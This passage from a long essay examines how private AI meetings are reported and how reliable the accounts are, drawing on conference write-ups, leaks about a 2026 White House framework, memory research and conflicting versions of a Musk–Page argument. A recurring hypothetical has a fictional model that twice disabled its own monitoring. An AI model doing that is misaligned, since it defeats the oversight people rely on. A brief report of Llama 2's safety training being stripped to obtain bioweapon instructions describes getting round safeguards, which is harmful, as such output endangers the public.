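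Another attendee helped to run the conference in exchange for a place, and later posted a short description of it online. This person kept talks in one room on schedule during the day and met people in the evenings. The post names 11 people from the public attendee list but attributes no remarks to them. The writer mainly observes that policy specialists knew more about AI than expected, and that guests relaxed because the organisers had chosen them carefully. The account is unobjectionable, but readers learn little from it about what the guests thought of AI risk.

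The organisers also published signed comments in Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve*. They asked a few attendees for their impressions, put some passages in bold and introduced the collection with two themes, one of which was that people had gained valuable insights and relationships. The eight contributors include Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who found that people on the left and right shared her worries about how much AI assistants will know about their users. The comments are easy to attribute, but hosts who pick the contributors are unlikely to collect many complaints. The organisers did, however, link to five accounts by other attendees and thank their "constructive critics".

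Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the closing talk and published the text himself as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He compares people today to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and sees only clothes on a chair or a lampshade, but people who turn on the light now see real creatures, by which Clark means powerful and unpredictable AI systems. In Pariser's shorter version, a child fears that the shapes are monsters, turns on the light and finds that they are.

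Pariser conveys Clark's conclusion accurately but merges the two halves of the comparison. Clark says the fear was once mistaken and no longer is, which makes him sound less like someone who has always expected monsters. Pariser also leaves out Clark's appeal to the audience to tell "far more people beyond these venues" about their worries and to listen to the answers.

But Pariser reports an important exchange that Clark's text leaves out. The first questioner asked why Clark was building such a company if he was so afraid. Clark replied, in Pariser's paraphrase, that Anthropic had to understand the dangers and disclose them so that governments would regulate the industry. He added that disclosure might soon expose the company to lawsuits, and he raised the idea of legal protection for companies that report harms caused by their own products. In a preamble to the published text, Clark addressed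 a different question, saying that his argument does not depend on whether AI systems are sentient.

A speaker's own text is the best source for their argument, and outsiders can use it without breaking confidentiality. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, Ingram (2025) discussed Clark's text three days after it appeared. But speakers choose what to publish and can polish it first, so audience questions often appear only in someone else's notes. The organisers have posted videos of the talks they recorded, so readers can compare those videos with the speakers' texts.

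### Unofficial talks in China

In April 2026 three Americans spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing the risk that people will lose control of advanced AI. They published their account, *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), on 13 May, just before Presidents Trump and Xi met. They had spoken at two forums and held private discussions with "researchers, officials, industry representatives, and others", none of whom they name.

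Mark Beall, Karson Elmgren and Steven Kelly describe their own contributions in some detail. Beall argued for restraint using both Western and Confucian ideas. Elmgren explained technical ways to monitor AI systems too complex for people to supervise directly. Kelly presented a method, adapted from intelligence work, for spotting early signs that people are losing control. The three write that they listened carefully and learned that there is a basis for structured dialogue between the two countries, but they don't report any arguments or objections from Chinese participants.

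They may have had good reasons for this. A Chinese official who spoke frankly could get into trouble if colleagues recognised a remark, and the visitors want to be invited back. But the visitors also went to China to argue for cooperation, and their finding supports that argument. Readers can't tell whether the Chinese participants shared the visitors' fears, wanted something else from the talks or were being polite. The statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety are better evidence of Chinese views, at least among scientists, because Chinese participants signed them.

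### Disputed notes

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, attended the 2017 conference that voted on the Asilomar Principles. The organisers discouraged guests from reporting who had said what. Alexander therefore offered ten general impressions, and attributed almost no remarks to named people, in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) on his blog Slate Star Codex.

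Some participants' accounts help explain the principles. Alexander considered most of the principles "generic platitudes", yet the guests had argued about them seriously. At his own table, a moderator led a calm discussion to what seemed the obvious answer, but his girlfriend and friends told him that other tables "did everything short of come to blows". He also wrote that the conference had made everyone believe that everyone valued research on aligning AI with human goals, whether or not that was true. The published principles mention neither the arguments nor this effect on the guests.

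One expert cited a theorem to dismiss concern about the suffering of AI systems that learn from rewards. Alexander described the remark and admitted that he might have misunderstood it or missed a joke. A host's report would probably have left out the expert's remark, Alexander's doubt, or both.

At first, readers complained that these notes were too discreet. Alexander had praised his moderator, "a Harvard philosophy professor", without giving a name, and readers immediately began guessing who it was. One wondered what the secrecy could achieve, since the comment was flattering and most people at the conference would know who was meant. Another found no Harvard philosophy professor on the list of participants, so the description may have been slightly wrong. The organisers had been less secretive, publishing videos from the conference in their newsletter, FLI (2017), four days before the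 notes appeared.

Notes from a 2021 session with Sam Altman caused a more serious dispute. Altman answered questions at an online meeting for readers of Alexander's newer blog, with room for 250 people, on condition that nobody recorded or transcribed it. One attendee, frustrated to have found no record of an earlier session, took notes and posted more than 30 short points on a public forum. The attendee warned that the notes were incomplete and might contain mistakes, and invited corrections.

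The first objection, within about a day, was that the notes were inaccurate. Sean McCarthy was "alarmed by how much they misrepresented" Altman, according to *All of Sean McCarthy's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects his posts on the forum. Others who had attended disputed particular points:

| Subject | The notes | What others remembered |
|---|---|---|
| The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human | GPT-5 might pass it, but this was probably not worth the effort | OpenAI had no plans to try, although it could probably succeed with a lot of work |
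| People merging with AI | The most likely path to a good outcome | If the outcome is good, some merging will probably have happened |
| AI that improves itself | A warning sign that AGI is arriving | A reason to expect sudden progress instead of gradual progress |

The first difference is mostly in emphasis. Another reader pointed out that all the claims about the Turing test were true and connected, and different people would care about different parts. On the third subject, the note-taker replied that Altman had mentioned self-improvement twice and the critic had probably missed the first mention.

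The second difference changes the meaning. Suppose 20 of 100 possible futures are good, and people merge with AI in 15 of the good ones and 60 of the bad ones. Merging then happens in 75% of good futures, which fits what the others remembered. But only 20% of the futures with merging are good (15 of 75), the same as for all 100, so merging doesn't make a good future more likely in this example. The note-taker accepted that the others' version was more precise.

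The notes also left out the audience's questions. One reader worried that Altman seemed to have said so little about safety. Attendees replied that he had mostly talked about what the audience asked, and had called safety one of his top few concerns.

Others later objected that publishing the notes at all was a breach of trust. One attendee insisted the session had been explicitly off the record. When nobody else remembered hearing those words, the attendee conceded that Altman had probably not used them, but still thought his wishes had been clear. Someone remarked that a recording would have helped establish what he had asked for.

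The forum's moderators disagreed. They contacted a person close to Altman, who was confident that Altman would want the post removed, and they took it down while they waited for his reply. Altman then told them that he liked to talk to this community in an "off the record-ish" way, and the notes stayed down. The note-taker supported the removal but pointed out that neither the invitation nor the hosts had forbidden anyone to write about the session.

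Supporters of removal argued that Altman would speak less freely, or not come back, if people published what he said. Opponents replied that the plans of a company building such powerful technology matter to everyone, and that a few hundred people should not be the only ones to know them. The first argument is stronger for a series of meetings than for a single one, and this was Altman's second session. But his condition was ambiguous, and a clear sentence from the hosts at the start would have prevented most of the quarrel.

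A participant's account of a private meeting can continue to circulate after it is taken down. In 2023 Altman met privately in London with about 20 software developers and company founders, and one of them described the meeting in a blog post. The author removed the post at OpenAI's request, but people in the field continued to study it, and Fortune (2023) reported its main points, including that a shortage of chips was holding OpenAI back. Readers could no longer check the original post to see how its author had qualified those points.

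### What people remember of a conversation

The attendee who wrongly remembered the words "off the record" made a common kind of mistake. The best-known study of such mistakes concerns John Dean, a lawyer in Richard Nixon's White House, who testified to the Senate in June 1973 about the Watergate cover-up. Dean described dozens of conversations in such detail that reporters called him a human tape recorder. Newspaper clippings had helped him put events in order. Soon afterwards the public learned that Nixon had been recording his meetings.

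The psychologist Ulric Neisser, in *John Dean's Memory* (1981), compared Dean's testimony with transcripts of two meetings with Nixon. Hardly anything in Dean's account of the conversation on 15 September 1972 matched the transcript. Dean remembered Nixon praising his work at the start, which the transcript does not show. He also remembered warning Nixon that the cover-up might unravel, when he had actually been reassuring. His account of the second meeting, on 21 March 1973, was more accurate, especially about a report to Nixon that he had prepared in advance. However, he misplaced that meeting's discussion of paying a million dollars in hush money, assigning it to a meeting eight days earlier.

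Yet Dean was right on the main point, that there was a cover-up and Nixon knew about it and took part. Neisser concluded that Dean had remembered what a long series of conversations had in common and had attached it to particular ones. People who attend many AI workshops are likely to do the same. They may give a fair account of what researchers in the field believe and still be wrong about who said it, when, and at which workshop.

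Experiments show that people can repeat little of a conversation. Laura Stafford and John Daly, in *Conversational Memory* (1984), had pairs of students talk for seven minutes, then immediately report everything they could remember. On average, they reproduced about 10% of the ideas in the conversation. In a 1987 follow-up by Stafford and two other colleagues, the figure was about 4% after a month. At those rates, a guest at a session containing 200 ideas would remember 20 on leaving the room and eight a month later.

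A workshop guest would probably remember the important points better than the students did. The students were making conversation and had little reason to remember it, and the researchers counted trivial ideas along with interesting ones. People also recognise much more than they can recall unprompted. The figures are a better guide to how much detail a guest forgets than to whether they remember the main argument.

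These limits affect the three kinds of account differently. Newman could argue from his own career without remembering what anyone else had said at the workshop. Someone describing the mood of a conference needs only a general impression. But someone reporting a remark from memory has to get the content, the speaker and the strength of the claim right, and a word such as "probably" is easy to forget.

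Notes taken at the time help a great deal because they stop the memory from changing further, but they are still far from a transcript. *Accuracy of Investigators' Verbatim Notes* (2000), by Michael Lamb and colleagues, compared notes that interviewers had tried to write word for word with audio recordings of the same 20 interviews, all with children in suspected abuse cases. The notes omitted 25% of the relevant details the children had given and 57% of what the interviewers had said. They linked only 44% of the details to the right kind of question, and they tended to make answers to narrow questions look like answers to open ones.

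The notes on Altman's session had the same weakness, because readers could mistake his answer to somebody else's question for something he had chosen to announce. The note-taker also admitted missing parts of answers while writing down earlier ones. A journalist from the technology newsletter Platformer had a similar problem at a dinner with Altman. The restaurant was loud, so the journalist couldn't rely fully on a phone recording, and told readers that the quotations were short because they came from handwritten notes.

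One reader of the Altman notes, unsure which points to trust, suggested that attendees write a more precise version together in a private document and then share it. Doing this before the notes went online would have caught the mistake about merging with AI and perhaps restored the questions. Carlini went further and let people rewrite the views he had attributed to them. This removes nearly all the errors but also lets people take back things they did say.

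## News reports from people who were in the room

A journalist who covers a closed meeting usually has to rely on guests' accounts. Suppose somebody from Joan Petrie's workshop talks to a newspaper, which prints: "A new model at Halden AI twice disabled its own monitoring, according to two people familiar with the matter. The company declined to comment." The guest has broken the Chatham House Rule by naming Halden, but regulators now know which company to ask. Readers still can't tell whether both people heard Petrie speak or one heard her and told the other.

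Hosts may also release a summary, which covers the themes they want to publicise. Guests may talk to reporters at the door, where they tend to repeat positions they have already taken in public. Sometimes a source hands over an agenda or a draft, which the reporter can quote exactly, although the final version may differ. Before publishing, the reporter asks the people and companies in the story for comment. Neither "declined to comment" nor "did not respond" confirms the story. The first means that somebody received the question and chose not to answer it, while the second may only mean that nobody read the email.

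### What "people familiar with the matter" means

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, publishes its rules on unnamed sources in its *News Values and Principles*. The source must provide information, not opinion or speculation, and that information must be vital to the story and unavailable on any other terms. The source must be reliable and in a position to know. A manager must approve the use of the material. AP normally wants more than one source, but it makes rare exceptions when an authoritative person gives a very detailed account. The story should explain why the source wanted anonymity and describe the source as fully as the agreement allows.

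Readers see only the description of the source that the reporter and source agreed on. "A person in attendance" heard the discussion. "A person familiar with the matter" might be a guest, a guest's boss, a lobbyist who saw somebody's notes or an official who helped plan the event. Readers can infer from the second phrase that the reporter believes the person knows something, but not how the person knows it. The stated reason for anonymity seldom helps, because it usually explains why the source could get into trouble, not why the source decided to talk.

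### The Senate forum of September 2023

On 13 September 2023, Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, held a day-long forum on AI that was closed to the press and public. More than 60 senators heard from about 20 guests, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman, trade union leaders and researchers. Schumer told reporters he had asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI, and "every single person raised their hands". The question was as broad as the vaguest recommendation at Petrie's workshop, so a person could raise a hand whether they wanted a licence for every large model or a few technical standards.

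AP got a fuller account from an attendee, who asked for anonymity because of the forum's rules. The attendee said that Musk and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt raised existential risks, Zuckerberg discussed open and closed models, and IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed licensing. Outsiders could check much of this, because Musk spoke to reporters about "civilizational risk" that day and IBM published its opposition to licensing under Krishna's name. The attendee's account seems to have been accurate, but on these points readers mostly learned what the speakers were already saying in public.

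The Washington Post's unnamed sources described an exchange that was not in any official account. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of technology companies, said his group had spent $800 and a few hours removing the safety controls from Meta's Llama 2 model, which then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find such information on the internet.

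Meta published Zuckerberg's prepared remarks, which presented safety and access as the two main issues for AI. They were written beforehand, so they could hardly include an answer to Harris. Harris later talked on his own podcast about criticising Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg, so one participant has confirmed the criticism on the record. The account of Zuckerberg's answer still comes only from the Post's sources. Harris's cost figure is plausible, because *BadLlama* reported weeks later that researchers had removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. That result does not show whether the instructions would have worked, or whether Zuckerberg was right that they were easy to find.

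Schumer's office also posted written statements from participants. These are the best source for what each guest wanted Congress to do, but they don't show how participants responded to each other. Schumer's own account emphasizes the agreement in the room, while the Post's gives more attention to the argument.

### The White House meeting of 4 August 2026

Reporters had much less official material in August 2026. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June calling for a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced AI models. Developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release, and certain "trusted partners" would also get it early. Officials had until 1 August to write the framework.

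*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026) reports on a meeting that had not yet been announced. It cites people who wanted anonymity for that reason, and credits the technology publication The Information with reporting the plan first. The White House and the three companies declined to comment.

The day before the meeting, a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes the official as saying that the government was talking to "many more" partners than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The official also said that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone". Axios did not name the official, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also relies on an unnamed official, possibly the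 same one. An official who gives the White House's own message takes little personal risk, so anonymity in such a case mainly means that nobody has to defend the words later.

Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting. It attributes the details to "multiple sources briefed on meetings held at the White House", which could mean people who attended or people who heard about the meetings afterwards. According to them:

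- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly.
- It excludes open models, which anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.
- Models under review would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who had access to them.
- Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the reviews.

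Axios did not claim to have a copy, although the detail about open models suggests that a source had read the text closely.

Other outlets also reported the exclusion of open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributed it to three people who had described private conversations to Politico. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), in the Daily Signal, reported that open models were exempt for now but that officials were considering adding them. A Chinese report, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), cited two attendees who also said the exemption was for the time being. The accounts are compatible, because officials could exempt open models now while considering whether to include them later. But someone who read only the Politico report would probably have expected the exemption to last.

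#### Small changes with large effects

Several details changed as other writers repeated them. For example, the order allows the government access for *up to* 30 days before release, but SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that companies would have to provide access *at least* 30 days before. A company that handed over a model five days before launch would comply with the order but not with the requirement as SiliconANGLE reported it.

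Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, without specifying whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, thought this seemed to mean the developers' own staff, and made clear that she was interpreting Axios. The campaign group Protect Democracy later sued for the text. Its court filing, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), states without qualification that the limit applies to "company employees". That may be right, but the order also called for rules on insider risk for the period when the government has access, so the limit could apply to officials. The difference matters because stopping OpenAI's engineers from using their own unreleased model would burden the company much more than restricting officials.

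Reports also differed on a possible follow-up event. People familiar with the meeting told Semafor that officials planned a public event later in August to promote the framework. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, wrote that attendees had floated the idea of a future event, "perhaps to continue discussing it". According to the Chinese report, which cites coverage after the meeting, attendees were considering another meeting to settle the details. Another working meeting, unlike a promotional event, implies that the policy was unfinished.

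Accounts also differ on who was there. Semafor described a handful of firms, Forlini's sources mentioned "a variety of smaller companies", and the Chinese report put the number at more than ten. Axios referred to "meetings" in the plural, so some sources may have attended different sessions.

#### What later evidence showed

The Freedom of Information Act lets people request US government records, and an agency that withholds records may have to list them. Protect Democracy's lawsuit first produced 132 pages in September, which *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described as almost entirely redacted. On 30 October the government listed 30 more records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the list, which gives each record's date, length and general subject.

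| Claim in August | Source of the claim | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The framework was complete by 1 August | White House official, to Axios | Supported: the list includes a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July |
| The White House would not publish it | Three unnamed sources, to Axios | Correct as of 30 October |
| The framework was unclassified | Implied by the official quoted in Axios | Doubtful: the government withheld it partly on national security grounds |
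| Open models are exempt | Unnamed sources, to several outlets | No public document confirms or contradicts it |
| A public event would promote the framework in August | Unnamed sources, to Semafor | Unconfirmed |
| The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement | Nolan, without a stated source | The other accounts describe a briefing and mention no agreement |

The second claim comes from Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Sources are often more reliable about an official decision like this than about what a text means, because a decision is easy to remember and hard to misinterpret. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the White House did hold a public event with AI leaders, but it took place on 29 September and may have been unrelated to the event that Semafor's sources expected.

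The third claim had consequences in court. Protect Democracy argued in September that the framework appeared to be unclassified, partly because of the official's remark to Axios. In October, the government cited an exemption for classified information and warned of "grave damage to national security". The official may have been imprecise, or somebody may have classified the document afterwards. American rules allow this under some conditions, even after someone has requested the document. If the official had spoken on the record, reporters could have asked which explanation was correct.

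The list also shows that officials were choosing trusted partners more than a month before they finished the framework, a fact missing from the leaks. Of the 30 records, 28 are messages telling AI companies which partners could use a model before release, and the earliest dates from 25 June. The August reports had described the choice of partners mainly as an open question about how the new framework would work.

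### A draft order and a telephone call

An accurate leak can still mislead readers about what will happen. On 20 May, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) described the then-current draft of the order. In response, a White House official called discussion of potential executive orders "speculation". ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* combined Axios' reporting with a single-source Reuters story and a Politico report that a signing was expected within a day or so.

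Trump rejected the draft on 21 May and cancelled the signing. According to The Next Web, the draft would have required a 90-day review, whereas the order he signed in June asked companies to volunteer models for up to 30 days. The official's word "speculation" was misleading, since the draft existed. But ITPro's title was wrong about what Trump wanted, because his staff had written the draft and he had not yet approved it.

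In April, Vice President JD Vance held a conference call with Musk, Altman and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The call followed a White House briefing on Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit software flaws. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* quotes Vance as telling them, "We all need to work together on this."

TheWrap cites "multiple media reports" for the list of participants without naming any of the reports, and it gives no source for the quotation from Vance. Readers can't tell whether a participant wrote the sentence down, an aide summarised it or Vance's office supplied it. TheWrap also calls the event an "ad-hoc AI safety summit", which makes a phone call sound more like a negotiation. The call is plausible, but the article is weak evidence for Vance's exact words. An article that repeats a private quotation should at least name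 the outlet that first published it, so readers can check how that outlet described its source.

### Private talks in Geneva and a mathematics meeting in Berkeley

A report that relies on unnamed guests can be much stronger when the host speaks on the record. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian AI company Cohere had met Chinese AI experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. Several of its sources had attended but did not want to be named. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, had convened the talks, and its chief executive, Salman Shaikh, explained their purpose on the record.

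The report is therefore good evidence that the talks took place and that AI safety was on the agenda. It is weaker evidence that governments approved. An unnamed negotiator said that the White House and officials in Britain and China knew about the talks, but people who run unofficial diplomacy have an interest in appearing to have official backing, and officials can know about a meeting without supporting it.

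A named source still gives only one person's view. In June 2025 Scientific American reported on a meeting in Berkeley where about 30 mathematicians tried to write problems that OpenAI's o4-mini model could not solve. The participants had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Much of the story followed Ken Ono, a mathematician at the University of Virginia, who recalled colleagues describing such models as approaching "mathematical genius". The group still found ten problems the model could not solve. Anyone could ask Ono to explain his remarks, but a reader would need to hear from several other participants to know whether his amazement was typical.

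### Why people talk, and how one source becomes several

Some sources talk because they think the public should know about a danger. Others want to influence a decision before it is final, embarrass a rival or test how people react to a plan. A company that finds a new rule vague can complain about it through a reporter without offending the officials who will review its models. Two of Mitchell's sources said some people in the industry felt they had received little guidance on how the framework would work. That complaint may well have been accurate, but publishing it was also useful to companies.

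Officials compete with one another too. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter cited "sources familiar" in describing a worsening clash between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross over the response to AI. Supporters of either man could benefit from a story that made the other's work look secretive or confused. Nothing published shows that they leaked the framework. A self-interested source can still be accurate, but the motive may affect which parts of a meeting the source mentions.

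Several reports may rely on the same sources, so the number of reports does not show how many people confirmed something. Axios and Mitchell each had at least two sources for the exemption of open models, Dahlkamp and colleagues had three, and the Chinese report cited two. That means at least nine people confirmed it if no sources overlapped, but there could have been as few as three if the outlets spoke to the same small group. Guests also compare impressions after a meeting, and most people remember few details of a conversation, so three honest people may repeat one person's mistake.

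Protect Democracy's court filing relies on Axios for its account of the framework's contents, as the footnotes show. Lawyers have to support what they tell a judge, but the filing is not a separate source for those details. CBS News and Semafor also credited Axios with reporting parts of the story first. Such credits help readers notice when several articles depend on the same original reporting.

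### The arguments for and against unnamed sources

Critics of unnamed sourcing can point to most of the errors above. An unnamed source does not have to answer follow-up questions and cannot easily correct a misunderstanding in public. Officials can try out a policy through a reporter and disown it if people object. Leaks may also make future guests more guarded, which would be a loss in talks between rival countries.

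Experts may then judge a policy they have not read. According to an article that the AI Now Institute excerpted on its website, the framework did not seem, from what had leaked, to address many core concerns about AI safety. The parts that had not leaked could have addressed some of them. In the same article, Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the institute, objected that the public could not examine the government's tests or see who was shaping the framework, which is true whatever the text contains.

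The best argument for reports from people who were in the room is that people with the information often can't speak openly, and on-the-record statements often reveal nothing. OpenAI's Chris Lehane, for example, published a blog post about the administration's expected action that week. SiliconANGLE quoted his hope for "a clear, credible, national framework", but the quote included no details of the framework his company was about to discuss.

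The unnamed sources gave outsiders enough detail to request the document. Mitchell reported that Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act within a day of the meeting. Protect Democracy filed its own request on 7 August and later narrowed it to four categories of records, the first of which was the text that an official had reportedly called complete by 1 August. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September more than 25 organisations from the left and right were asking the White House to publish the framework. The government refused, but its list of withheld records confirmed the document's title, date and length.

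Readers can also hold the journalists responsible. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett published their three sources' claims under their own names, and Politico's reputation would suffer if they were wrong. The reporters also know who the sources are, so they can ask how each one learned about the exemption and stop trusting anyone who misled them. They could have told readers a little more with little risk to the sources, such as how many of the three had attended the meeting and whether any of them had read all seven pages.

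## Books that rebuild private meetings, and the court records that test them

Reporters usually publish within days of a private meeting, when its guests still have a lot to lose by talking. An author who spends two or three years on a book can interview more people, ask follow-up questions and sometimes use emails that a lawsuit has made public. But memories fade, and people who have often told a story may remember their telling better than the event.

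Writers who reconstruct private meetings in books usually did not attend them, but their scenes often include gestures, weather and dialogue, so readers can easily mistake the scenes for eyewitness accounts.

### How authors rebuild a conversation

Suppose an author decides in 2029 to describe the workshop where Joan Petrie said that her company's new model had twice switched off its own monitoring. The author interviews as many guests as possible, asking what each remembers before mentioning what the others said. People the guests talked to that evening are worth finding too, since one of them may have kept a message about it. Emails and calendars can settle the date. Finally, the author describes the scene to Petrie and Halden AI and asks them to correct it. A cautious author would then let the evidence decide how the remark appears in the book:

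| Best evidence for the remark | What the author could print |
|---|---|
| A recording | Petrie's exact words in quotation marks |
| A guest's notes from the same day, with the whole sentence | The sentence in quotation marks, with an endnote citing the notes |
| Two guests who remember the incident but word it differently | A paraphrase: Petrie said that a new model had twice disabled its own monitoring |
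| A guest's friend, who heard the story over dinner | Nothing, until somebody who was in the room confirms it |

Many authors are less strict and put remembered dialogue in quotation marks. Karen Hao explains her rules in the author's note to *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI. She quotes emails and messages only from copies or court filings, and otherwise paraphrases them. She rebuilt spoken dialogue from people's memories, notes made at the time and some recordings. In most cases, she or her fact-checkers asked people to repeat a remembered quotation several months later, to see whether it had changed.

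Asking people the same question again exposes those who are improvising. It works less well on a favourite anecdote, because someone who has told a story many times will probably tell it the same way, whether or not it is accurate.

Cade Metz required at least two sources for each event and significant detail in *Genius Makers* (2021), his history of the researchers behind modern AI. This protects readers from one person's invention or mistake, unless the second source heard the story from the first.

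Publishers often advertise how many interviews an author did. C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao's new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence* quotes Hao as saying that *Empire of AI* draws on more than 300 interviews with around 260 people. Justin Hendrix, who interviewed her for a podcast, said the book also rests on seven years of her reporting. For *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, W. W. Norton's *The Optimist* gives a total of more than 200 interviews, while Linden Tree Books' *The Optimist* gives more than 250. These totals show how thorough an author was overall, but little about how well any single scene is sourced. OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023, so very few people could describe its private discussions first-hand.

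A main subject who cooperates with a book can correct mistakes about private conversations, but can also supply a flattering version of them. Altman was unhappy to learn of Hagey's book, and she prepared to write it without him, which journalists call a "write-around". He later gave her several long interviews, according to *Sam Altman Biography*, an interview with Hagey.

Walter Isaacson told Shumita Basu of Apple News that he had set two conditions for his biography of Elon Musk. Musk would give him unusually close access and would not read the book in advance. This kept Musk from cutting what he disliked, but it also meant he could not catch errors before publication. Isaacson wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off Starlink satellite coverage near Crimea during a Ukrainian attack. After an excerpt appeared, Musk said coverage there had never been on, and Isaacson accepted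 that he had misunderstood.

When Isaacson talked with Musk, it was not always clear what he could publish. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), a Time magazine adaptation of his Musk biography, describes a conversation in Austin, Texas, that March. Musk asked him to leave his phone indoors in case somebody used it to listen in, and only later agreed that Isaacson could use what he had said about AI. Isaacson quotes Musk at length from that afternoon without saying whether he took notes or relied on memory.

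Readers can sometimes work out where a scene came from. Isaacson describes a conversation in the canteen of Musk's rocket factory, where Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, told Musk to add AI to his list of threats to humanity. Isaacson quotes Hassabis by name about the visit, so Hassabis is a likely source for the rest. The New York Times later described the same conversation, over lunch. Musk worries about war and asteroids in Isaacson's account and about overpopulation in the newspaper's, and only the newspaper has Hassabis saying that machines could follow people to Mars and destroy them there. Hassabis's warning about AI leaves Musk silent in both accounts. The differences are unimportant, and two people could easily remember the same lunch that way.

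### Musk and Page argue about the future of humanity

A quarrel between Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, matters much more. At a party in California, they argued about whether people should let AI displace them, and Page accused Musk of prejudice in favour of his own species. There is no known recording of the argument. Musk has often told the story to explain why he helped found OpenAI.

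*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), a book about the future of AI, gives an eyewitness account. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, was a guest at the party and had dinner with Page that evening. Isaacson's version appeared six years later, and *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation, followed three months after that. Musk told the story under oath on 28 April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. The Ringer's *Elon Musk Takes the Stand for … Uh, Humanity?* (2026) quotes his testimony at some length, and *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) adds a date.

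| Version | When | Where | Words quoted | Source of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, 2017 | 18 July 2015 | A party in Napa Valley given by Musk and his wife, by the pool | "specieist" | The author, who was there |
| Isaacson, September 2023 | Musk's birthday party in 2013 | Napa Valley | "specist"; Musk answers that he is "pro-human" | None named |
| Metz and colleagues, December 2023 | July 2015, at a party for Musk's 44th birthday | Napa Valley, near a fire pit beside a pool | "specieist"; Musk later calls it "the last straw" | More than 80 interviews, two of them with party guests |
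| Musk's testimony, April 2026 | 2015, according to Roytburg | Page's home, according to The Ringer | "species-ist"; human extinction "will be fine as long as AI survives" | Musk, under oath |

In all four versions, Musk fears that AI will destroy or replace humanity, while Page is much less worried and accuses him of favouring humans. Three of the versions are set at a party in Napa Valley.

Isaacson dates the argument to 2013, while the other accounts date it to 2015. The evidence for 2015 is much better. Tegmark was present, gives an exact day and published his account only two years later, and the newspaper had spoken to two guests. Tegmark also remembers Page ordering a children's book during their conversation, so an old order confirmation might settle the date. Tegmark's account and the newspaper's may still differ by a night. The newspaper puts the argument on the first night of a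 three-day party, but Tegmark's date, 18 July, was a Saturday, which would be the second night if the party began on the Friday.

After describing the quarrel, Isaacson writes that Musk was "therefore dismayed" to learn, at the end of 2013, that Google planned to buy DeepMind. If the quarrel took place in 2015, it came more than a year after that purchase and cannot have caused Musk's dismay. Isaacson's order of events also looks doubtful elsewhere. He places the only meeting of a DeepMind safety council before Musk's visit to President Obama in May 2015, but Metz and colleagues date the first meeting of the company's ethics board, apparently the same event, to 14 August 2015.

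If the party was in 2015, there is a different problem with Musk's testimony. Roytburg reports that Musk told the court OpenAI exists because Page called him a "specieist". But by then Musk had already tried to stop Google buying DeepMind, pledged money for AI safety research in January 2015 and warned Obama in May. Emails from the case show that Altman suggested an AI project to him on 25 May, so that someone other than Google might develop the technology first. On 24 June Altman sent him a plan for a lab, and Musk replied, "Agree on all." If the party was on 18 July, the two men had been discussing a lab for nearly two months before the insult. The insult may well have hardened Musk's resolve, but it can't be the whole reason OpenAI exists.

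Some of the accounts can be reconciled. Isaacson writes that Musk often stayed at Page's house in Palo Alto and raised the dangers of AI there late at night. The two may have had much the same argument several times, including at the house in 2013 and in Napa in 2015, and Page may have used the word more than once. Tegmark writes that Page made the accusation "at times" during the night in Napa. Someone who remembers a series of similar arguments could easily merge them into one scene, as John Dean did with his conversations with Nixon.

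#### What Page is supposed to have said

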